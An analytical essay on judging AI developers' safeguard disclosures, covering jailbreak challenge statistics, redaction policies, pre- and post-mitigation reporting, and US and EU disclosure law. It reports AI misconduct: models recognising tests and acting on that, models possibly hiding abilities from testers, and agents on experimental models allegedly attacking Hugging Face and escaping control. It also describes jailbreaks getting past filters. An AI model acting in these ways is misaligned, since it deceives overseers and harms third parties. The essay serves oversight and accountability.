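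## What system cards and risk reports reveal, and what a reader needs to check them

A developer can publish hundreds of pages about its safeguards without giving readers enough to tell how well the safeguards work. A reader needs seven things to judge a claim about a safeguard.

| What the reader needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The threat model | A filter that stops a curious student may not stop a well-funded laboratory |
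| What the safeguard covers, and who is exempt | A filter can't block a request it never screens |
| The tests, and who ran them | Engineers who built a filter may try only the attacks they designed it to stop |
| Results with and without the safeguard | A model that gives no harmful help may be well guarded, or may not know the answer |
| Wrongful blocks | A filter that blocked everything would never miss an attack |
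| Known failures | They show which kinds of attack get through |
| Time to repair | A flaw that stays open for a day does less harm than one that stays open for months |

The threat model determines what counts as a failure. One leaked answer does little harm if the danger is a novice who needs weeks of help to build a weapon, but it may be enough for an expert who lacks a single fact.

To judge a filter, readers need to know both how often it blocks harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones. Suppose a filter screens a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so it stops 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer loosens the filter and reports only that wrongful blocks have fallen by 85%, readers can't tell whether it still catches 99 harmful requests or only 60. Anthropic's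 August update cut wrongful blocks by about that much. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the updated biology filter still barred work with both medical and military uses, such as virology and toxicology. Readers can't tell from that description how often the filter catches the requests it should block.

### How much a clean test result proves

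Suppose a system card reports that testers attacked a filter 60 times and never got through. If each attack has the same probability of success, p, then the probability that all n attacks fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. If the true success rate were higher than this limit, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes in the test.

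| Attacks, all of which failed | Highest compatible success rate | Chance that 100 more attacks at that rate include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% | 99% |
| 300 | about 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10% |

Sixty failures therefore provide little reassurance about a filter that attackers can try as often as they like.

The rule also assumes that the attacks are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. Tests of safeguards often break this assumption. If a tester writes 300 prompts by making 30 small changes to each of ten templates, and prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has made only about ten independent attempts. The formula then gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of such templates that work.

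Skilled attackers break the assumption more seriously because they learn from each failure. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a filter on nearly every question in a subject. The challenge used eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filter on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. The last question took them at least three more hours even after they had solved the other seven.

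If Anthropic had stopped the challenge after each person had worked for 30 hours, it would have recorded thousands of failures and no universal jailbreak. The rule of three would have given a tiny success rate, even though four participants would later have succeeded. Participants also had an automated grader to score their answers, which a criminal would lack, and they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback on the sixth question. The challenge may therefore have made the filter look easier to beat than it would be in practice.

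The hours worked, the attackers' skill and the feedback they received are more informative about a test like this than the number of attempts. Trajectory Labs sent 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, and none got a complete attack from that model alone. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%. But the testers worked for only about 74 hours, and the successful attackers in the earlier challenge needed 50 hours each. The comparison is rough because the two tests covered different subjects and filters, but it suggests that the 6,500 requests were closer to one or two determined attacks than to thousands of separate trials.

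### Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025

Anthropic published the safeguards report when it released Claude Opus 4. This was the first model to get a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, though Anthropic had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic was mainly worried about people with basic scientific training who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acknowledged that its safeguards gave less protection against people who needed only a little help.

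The report is less clear about what the filters cover. According to a footnote in a companion document, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they at first covered only biological weapons. The public challenge had used questions about chemical weapons, so a reader has to compare the two documents to notice that some of the strongest evidence came from a different subject. The challenge also tested a different filter from the one Anthropic released, which was smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that the released filter might be easier to bypass.

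Before release, Anthropic tested the new filter on about 10,000 prompts, made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. The filter blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of cases. It also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks that outside testers had found against an early version, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. These are good results against old attacks but weaker evidence about attacks designed for the new filter. On two public sets of biology questions, the filter blocked only 64.6% and 72.3%. Those figures would look like a serious failure without Anthropic's explanation that the sets leave out the most dangerous questions, so it didn't expect the filter to block everything in them.

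Anthropic asked 24 people with no biology experience to plan how to obtain an infectious virus, to compare results with and without its safeguards. One group of eight could only search the internet, a second also had a model with no safeguards, and a third had the protected model and a jailbreak written by an expert. The second group did much better than the others. The third did about as well as the internet-only group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. This suggests that the jailbreak made the model's answers much less useful. However, with groups of eight, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might degrade the answers less.

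The report gives no rate of wrongful blocks in ordinary use. Its only figures are for a set of difficult biology questions, where retraining the filter on new attacks raised the rate from 17.9% to 21.5%. The report also mentions "a small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks, but doesn't give the exact number or explain how they worked.

Anthropic discloses more about repairs. It expected to fix many flaws in one to ten days, and deeper ones in weeks or months. In an experiment, it trained a filter on variations of earlier attacks and tested it on later ones, whose success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, though putting it into service could take days.

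Anthropic also made an unusually frank forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could mean 36 to 73 days a year. Such a forecast is valuable because readers can later compare it with what happened, as long as the developer publishes the dates it learned of and fixed each jailbreak.

Anthropic said it withheld parts of the internal report because they were proprietary, could help people who wanted to do harm, or were preliminary analyses it was still refining. The risk of helping someone do harm best explains the missing details of the threat model, since a list of the most promising routes to a weapon would be useful to someone choosing one. That an analysis is preliminary is a weaker reason to withhold it, because a developer can label it as preliminary and outsiders are most likely to improve it before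 it is finished. Anthropic notes in the report that it kept the details of its threat models and the arrangements for models running on partners' systems internal. It doesn't mark what is missing elsewhere, so a reader can't tell which reason applies to which gap.

The report also describes ongoing tests of whether the safeguards worked consistently across Anthropic's products. But the gap in filtering contractors' conversations lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report. A reader therefore needs a list of exemptions as well as a block rate.

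### The documents of 2026

Anthropic's recent system cards make it easier to compare results with and without safeguards, because the company releases each model both as Fable and as the less restricted Mythos. Paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic put both versions of the September model in one table. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than its Mythos counterpart on Terminal-Bench, a test of general computer tasks, because its cybersecurity filter interfered with unrelated work. The gap is a useful measure of how much ordinary users lose to wrongful blocks. After the previous model, Fable 5, returned to the market in July, many users thought it had become less capable. An outside testing group had to establish that Fable 5 was unchanged and that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to an older model.

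Other figures are harder to interpret. When it launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That estimate includes both justified and wrongful blocks, so it only sets an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrongful block. It is also an average over all users, and a biologist may trigger the safeguards every day even if most people never do.

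At the same launch, Anthropic described breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Within about three weeks of the release, someone had found a jailbreak, the US government had responded with export controls, and Anthropic had brought the model back with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only one known technique, so readers would also want to know how well the filter blocks variations of it that Anthropic didn't use in training.

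Anthropic now relies more on its own staff and software to find such flaws. It built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of outsiders who had competed for rewards between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its goal of matching or exceeding the outsiders' combined findings. When a stronger attacker finds no flaws, that is better evidence that the filters work. However, Anthropic set the goal, ran both tests and judged the comparison itself, so outside testers are still needed to look for methods its system may have missed.

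A reader also needs to know in advance what result would be alarming. In a test for the November card, experts who used Mythos 5.2 produced biological research that graders thought would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. None of the experts' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but objects that the card doesn't make clear how high the numbers would have had to be to reach the threshold.

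Models that recognise tests create a further problem. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a figure in the November card. In 43% of the automated tests of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, so readers don't know how far to discount the model's good results. Publishing the 43% was still useful, because otherwise nobody outside the company could have raised the question.

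Comparing companies is difficult because they test different things. OpenAI's published jailbreak results leave out its production filters, whereas the Trajectory Labs result for Fable 5.1 covers the whole product. If both companies reported a 99% block rate, the figures would not be equivalent, since OpenAI's product might be safer than its figure suggests. Google's shorter model cards give readers less to compare. To rank the three companies' safeguards, a reader would need all three to run the same attacks on their complete products and report the hours and skill involved.

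### What Anthropic may remove from a risk report

Voluntary policies and the law both affect what a company leaves out of its public documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version in mid-November. It lists four reasons for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic can also redact for other reasons. But it must now disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. Under this rule, it could no longer remove an entire appendix, including the title, without indicating that it had done so.

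Anthropic's policy requires it to give the full text to at least 200 employees. Before July, the policy required sharing it with all staff who had regular security clearance, but they now receive a version with minimal redactions. The change reduces the risk of a leak, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

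Outside reviewers see almost all of the report. Anthropic may withhold text from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and fear of leaks is not enough. It asks them to publish their views within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified and whether any of the removed text matters to their disagreements with the company. It may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. Experts in fields such as biology and security can then review the sections they know best, but there may be no outsider who reads the whole report, and some weaknesses may be visible only to someone who does. For example, the report might exempt a group of users from a filter in one section because another safeguard covers them, while a different section shows that the other safeguard was not working.

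Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (which helps oversee the company) judge the redactions. Outsiders may see such thresholds differently. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

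The trust can also request a review even when the two conditions don't hold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report and says he thinks it should next time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the reports but warns that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The redaction rules don't change that, because a reader who knows where text is missing still depends on the company for the evidence in the rest of the report.

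### Reporting results before and after safeguards

One proposal would make every developer publish two sets of results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want companies to test a version of each model that refuses nothing, and then the version that the public will use. The first test estimates the worst that could happen if someone stole the model or defeated its safeguards. The second shows how well the safeguards work. Together they lead to four different conclusions:

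| | The protected model refuses dangerous requests | The protected model helps with them |
|---|---|---|
| The unprotected model lacks dangerous abilities | Probably safe to release, even with its weights | Probably safe now, but the safeguards must improve before the next model |
| The unprotected model has dangerous abilities | Release it only through the company's own service, and guard the weights | Improve the safeguards before any release |

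If a company publishes only one set of results, readers cannot tell two of these cases apart. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the industry in March 2025, this was the usual practice. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with its safeguards on, and reported that refusals had increased but gave no rate. Anthropic had tested versions of its models that rarely refused requests, but not the versions with safeguards. Meta had summarised its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence. OpenAI did best, with a detailed comparison of both versions of o1. These models are now old, and at least Anthropic has since published both kinds of results.

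To show why both tests matter, Bowen and colleagues compared four models on chemistry. They estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests, and kept 39 that a filter classified as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 showed similar knowledge, each answering about 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But o1 was much better guarded, complying with only 10% to 15% of the unsafe requests, while GPT-4o complied with half.

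The comparison is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a ranking of the models. With 39 requests, 10% to 15% is only four to six answers. Bowen and colleagues also had no access to unprotected models, so their first measure was a stand-in. Their conclusions depended on the limit they set on the knowledge test. At 60%, GPT-4o was too dangerous to release without better safeguards, but at 80% it was acceptable for the time being.

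Bowen and colleagues argue that a developer should find out whether its safeguards work before it depends on them, even if its current model can't help to make a weapon, because the next model may be able to. They are answering people who object that one good argument for safety is enough, so a developer needn't show that a model refuses to help if it can't help anyway. Their answer is persuasive for companies that release a more capable model every few months.

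Another objection is that tests can underestimate what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. Bowen and colleagues treat the results as a minimum and recommend a margin of safety. They also concede that their proposal does little about models that deliberately deceive their testers. A model that hides its abilities would look safe in both tests.

The most practical objection is that a developer may have to build an unprotected version of a model just for the test, which would be more dangerous if stolen. Bowen and colleagues would restrict access to that version. They would also let companies publish only whether a model had passed a threshold, and give exact results and methods to a government institute that would write a public summary. This protects sensitive details, but readers learn little from a pass-or-fail result about how close a model came to the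 threshold. Results with and without a safeguard also don't show how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguard, so the proposal includes separate tests against determined attackers.

### Risk reports or safety cases

A second proposal is that developers should write risk reports instead of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The risk report proposed in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* would collect all the significant evidence about risk, favourable or not. It would include security incidents, model misbehaviour, broken commitments, staff interviews, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It wouldn't have to reach an overall conclusion.

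The main argument for requesting the strongest evidence on both sides is that researchers whose job is to show that a model is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, especially if they expect the company to release it anyway. Asking for both sides puts less pressure on them, though a company can still play down bad news. Experts also disagree widely about the dangers of advanced AI, and the evidence is useful to readers who would reject the company's argument.

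Critics worry that letting developers report evidence instead of making a safety case would shift the burden of proof. If a developer had to make a safety case and couldn't, readers would naturally conclude that it should stop, but if it only reported thin evidence, they would conclude that nobody had found a serious problem. Developers can also make evidence thin by not looking for it.

In reply, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof. But it predicts that they would respond to a demand for safety cases by writing bad ones, which would not cause enough alarm to stop them. This is a political judgment, and it would be wrong if a regulator had the power to reject a poor case and block the model. The paper also concedes to critics that developers should announce when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models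 are safe, and that a risk report could contain a safety case for independent reviewers to criticise.

Anthropic's documents already mix the two forms. The misalignment section of the company's August 2026 risk report argues for numbered claims, as a safety case does. There are eight, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The section then lists four limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

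The proposal is stricter about redactions than Anthropic's policy. Companies would remove only intellectual property with little bearing on risk, and perhaps very dangerous information, and independent reviewers would check each removal against a published policy. Whatever their style of argument, risk reports have the advantage that developers can publish them on a fixed schedule, whereas developers tend to write safety cases for new models. The failure to filter contractors' conversations for eleven months had little to do with any one release, and a report on the whole company is a more natural place to disclose such a failure than an argument for releasing a particular model.

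## What the law makes developers publish, file and withhold

Governments have begun to set rules that companies can't change, unlike the redaction rules Anthropic wrote for itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. Under all three regimes, developers publish some information about their safeguards and give officials other information in confidence, but European officials see far more than American ones.

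### California and New York

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A filter meant to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm therefore falls outside the law.

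A large developer must publish a framework, the law's term for a safety policy. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover. Several concern safeguards, including how the developer applies them, how it decides whether they are adequate, how it uses outsiders to test them, and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can contain this summary.

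These duties cover only part of what a reader needs to judge a safeguard. The law doesn't require a developer to publish how often its filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones, which attacks have worked, or how long repairs take. A developer could probably satisfy the law with a few paragraphs, so most of the detail in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards is still voluntary.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) allows the developer to redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A note that the company removed two paragraphs on filter thresholds to protect public safety would probably be enough.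 No official has to approve the redaction or routinely sees the missing text, but the full copy is kept in case of a later investigation.

Two kinds of document go only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both documents are exempt from public-records requests because the legislature judged that they might contain information that could threaten public safety. The public will instead get a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to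 the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A large developer that breaks this rule, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the law sets no penalty for smaller developers that violate them.

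Because developers must follow their own frameworks, each company writes the rule it will be judged by. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Whoever is right, the case gives other companies a reason to promise less, because it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards" than a promise to filter every conversation.

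New York's law copies most of California's, including the definition of a critical safety incident and, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows, the rules on redaction. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires every large developer to file a statement every two years covering its ownership and contact details, but not its safeguards.

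New York gives oversight of AI developers to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can write further rules, for example to make developers send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. The version of the act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let state officials see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor negotiated changes that removed this right, and they became law in March 2026. The new office might be able to restore some of it by regulation.

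Courts could still narrow such laws. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to block a California law other than SB 53 that requires summaries of training data. Sokhansanj explains that xAI bases its case on the Constitution's protections for free speech and for property, which xAI says includes trade secrets. The property argument would be weaker against SB 53, because developers can redact their trade secrets. Redaction wouldn't weaken the free speech argument, which concerns whether the state can make a company publish anything at all.

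### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Commission can also demand documents and run its own tests on a model.

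The code's chapter on safety and security has the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A signatory must give the AI Office its full framework and, by the time it puts a model on the market, a full model report. The report must describe every safeguard and its limitations, include random samples of test inputs and outputs, and explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is close to what Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's November system card. The signatory may redact these documents only if national security law requires it.

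The public sees much less. The code calls for publishing a summary of the framework and the model report only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it need not explain what it removed. European officials must protect trade secrets, but the EU's law on access to documents has no blanket exemption like the American ones. Anyone can request a document that the Commission holds, and the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

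| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public gets | Framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
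| What officials get in confidence | Summaries of internal-use risk, and incident reports within 15 days | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | Full framework and model report, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | For the public, protecting safeguards and commercial secrets; for officials, national security law only |
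| Must the company explain redactions? | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Can a records request force release of confidential reports? | No | No | Possibly |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission gained the power to fine these companies only in August 2026, and it can fine them for breaking the AI Act but not for breaking the code.

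### What happens when a filter fails

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that its filter for requests about biological weapons has been missing those written in a certain format since the model's release in January. As far as the company knows, nobody has exploited the flaw.

California and New York don't require a company to tell anyone that its filter on customers' requests is broken. A broken filter isn't a critical safety incident, which the laws define as one of four things: theft of or tampering with weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The regular summaries to officials wouldn't cover the filter either, because they concern the company's internal use of its models.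 The company could say nothing until it released its next model, when it would only have to summarise that model's assessments.

The company could not, however, keep claiming that the filter screens every request, because the claim would no longer be in good faith. If the framework promised such screening, the company might also be violating the law, but it has no duty to report itself. An employee who works on these risks could tell the attorney general, and SB 53 bars the company from retaliating if the employee reasonably believes that it has broken the law.

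In Europe, a signatory must update its model report if a flaw materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. It must complete the update within a "reasonable" time and send it to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months. So the AI Office would probably learn of a serious flaw within weeks, and the public might later see a sentence about it in a summary.

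The timetable changes if someone gets hurt:

| What happened | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter missed requests, with no known harm | No report | No report | Updated model report in a reasonable time, if the flaw is serious enough |
| A user exploited the flaw and made three people seriously ill | Probably no report | Probably no report | Within 15 days |
| A user exploited the flaw and made 60 people seriously ill | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

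The middle row follows from the American definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 victims. A company's lawyers would have a good case that three victims are not a sign of a catastrophic risk coming to pass, though one could argue that they are.

The American laws are therefore weakest on confidential reporting to officials, where the argument for secrecy is also weak. If the developer published the flaw on 2 March, attackers could use it before the repair was ready. Telling a few officials in confidence would be much less dangerous, and they could check that the repair was made. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations are a real example of this gap. The public learned about them from a risk report that the company publishes under its own policy. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require confidential reports of serious safeguard failures, even if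 no one was harmed.

### Securities filings

Anthropic's S-1, its filing to sell shares to the public, is meant to inform investors. US securities law requires a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which can differ greatly from what matters for public safety. Suppose a broken filter exposes the public to a small chance of a terrible attack but would cost only $5 million to fix. Investors in a company with $50 billion in revenue might not consider that important, though they would care about a harmless but embarrassing fault that drove away a tenth of its customers.

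Anthropic's S-1, filed in October 2026, has 90 pages on risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). In it, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. But a long list of dangers can contain little about how well the company guards against them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. In his view, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. It has a commercial reason to do so, since a promise to delay a profitable product may put investors off.

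Anthropic amended the filing in November to disclose that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This may be the most useful disclosure in either document for a safety researcher, because crossing such a threshold can bring stricter duties under that policy. But it concerns the pace of research and doesn't measure whether filters, monitors or protections for the model weights work.

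Securities law is better at punishing misleading statements than at making companies disclose technical detail. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue the company over a material falsehood in the S-1 without proving that it meant to deceive them. A warning can also mislead by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had left its general warnings about security unchanged after it discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. An AI developer that writes "our safeguards may fail" while it knows of a serious failure takes the same risk. A company can generally redact immaterial terms from the contracts it attaches to a filing, but it can't omit a material fact just because it is awkward. The technical details of a filter will rarely be material,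 so a company can usually omit them.

### How lawsuits affect disclosure

Any description of a safeguard may later be used in court. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. They accuse it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* presents that state's case as one about deception. OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children and will keep improving them, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

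California's suit of 16 November concerns OpenAI's internal safeguards. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments. California brought the suit under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The attack probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 unless the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls.

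The older laws may also expose a company to larger penalties. California's unfair-competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, mostly for misleading material about its pelvic mesh implants. A company that worries about being penalized for each statement has a reason to publish fewer claims about safety.

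Suppose a developer could describe its filter in three ways. It could say that it takes safety seriously, which is so vague that courts often treat it as sales talk. It could say that the filter stops attackers, which is false if the company knows of attacks that work. Or it could say that the filter stopped 297 of 300 attacks in May and that testers have since found two more ways past it. The third description is accurate and would be hard to challenge as deceptive. But if someone later uses one of those two methods to cause harm, the description is also written proof that the company knew about the flaw.

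In its complaint, California argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, citing OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over almost a decade. The state also reveals that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Other companies may conclude that anything they tell a regulator in private could appear in a public lawsuit.

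Withholding information has not protected OpenAI either. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigations by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they hold up, general reassurances are risky too, because the phrases California challenges are fairly vague. The state argues that they were misleading because they differed so much from what OpenAI knew or should have noticed.

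On balance, the suits penalise confident reassurance more than they reward accuracy. A developer can respond by publishing its failures or by saying less, and saying less is easier. Lawsuits therefore work best alongside a law that requires developers to disclose specific facts, so that they can't just say less. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith helps by protecting a company that publishes an honest figure and later finds that it was wrong. But the exception doesn't apply to claims under other laws, and California's unfair-competition law generally doesn't require proof that a company intended to deceive.

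### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

No US federal law yet requires AI developers to describe their safeguards to the public. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could check whether a safeguard works as the company describes it, and neither state law requires such an independent check. However, Reuters reported no deadline for publishing the auditors' findings.

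Congress has enacted none of the three main proposals before it. According to Transformer's December account, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have no fixed measure against which to judge a company's description of its safeguards.
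- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The company would have to convince an official that its safeguards were good enough, and could no longer just publish a summary.
- The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would depend less on what a company chose to write down. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would add to the pressure from lawsuits in both directions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

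All three would mainly inform the government. Ordinary readers would benefit if the regulator published its conclusions, or if its power to block a model made companies more careful about their claims.

### Whether release is the right time

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish reports on particular models when they release them. This timing is convenient because companies already test a model and write a system card then, but it is also when they are in the greatest hurry. If a missing document can delay a launch, staff will be under heavy pressure to finish it on time, even if they do it badly. Safety researchers may spend the last weeks before a launch filling in a report instead of looking for flaws.

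The more serious objection is that much of the danger may come before release, or without one. If a developer starts using a model internally in February and releases it in June, a report on release day comes after four months in which the model could have escaped control or a thief could have stolen its weights. If the developer never releases the model, no report appears. The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern because the models were experimental. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. Even a perfect system card for the released product would have contained little about the conditions that allowed the attack. Johnson adds that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions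 to restrain them.

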